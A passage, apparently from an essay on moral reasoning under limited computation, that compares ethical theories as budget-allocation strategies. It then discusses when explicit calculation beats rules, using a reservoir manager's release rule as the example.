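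Kanwal and colleagues interpret ethical theories as ways of allocating a limited budget. They call these interpretations caricatures.

| Theory | Breadth | Depth | How it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | High | Moderate | Adds up welfare |
| Deontology | Moderate | Moderate | Rules out some actions in advance |
| Contractualism | Low | High | Looks at whoever fares worst |
| Virtue ethics | Very low | None | Relies on dispositions learned earlier |
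| Care ethics | Local | Moderate | Focuses on close relationships |

None of this follows from the mathematics, but it does help explain why someone might reason differently about a tax system and a quarrel between friends. It is much less convincing as an account of the theories themselves, because the framework measures every strategy by how far it falls short of maximum total welfare. People who hold constraints for their own sake would refuse to kill one patient to save five even with unlimited computing power. An evaluator who considers only the worst-off person also has a different goal from one who adds up welfare, and more computing power wouldn't remove their disagreement.

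### Choosing between a calculation and a rule

Explicit calculation is most useful when the stakes are large compared with the effort of the analysis, there is time to do it, and the options are few or structured so that they are easy to search. The evaluator should also have good data and little to gain personally from a particular answer. Calculation is also more useful in unfamiliar cases, because the experience behind a rule may not apply to them, and when rules conflict. Mill and Hare both thought people should settle such conflicts by considering everyone's interests.

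Following a rule works better than calculating in emergencies, in frequent decisions with little at stake, and when people are tempted to favour themselves. It also works better when other people have to plan around the decision, as the farmers do, and when the evaluator's mistakes are likely to lose more value than a perfect calculation would gain.

The manager can often combine the two by calculating in advance. With the original losses, an operating rule could require a release whenever the forecast chance of overtopping is above 1 in 12. The manager can then act within minutes, and the farmers can tell from the forecast what will happen to their water. The rule will need exceptions, for instance if an inspection finds a crack in the dam. Mill thought people should acknowledge exceptions openly and define their limits where possible, so they don't spread further than necessary. For the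 reservoir, that means writing down before the storm season which findings allow the manager to depart from the rule and who has to confirm them.
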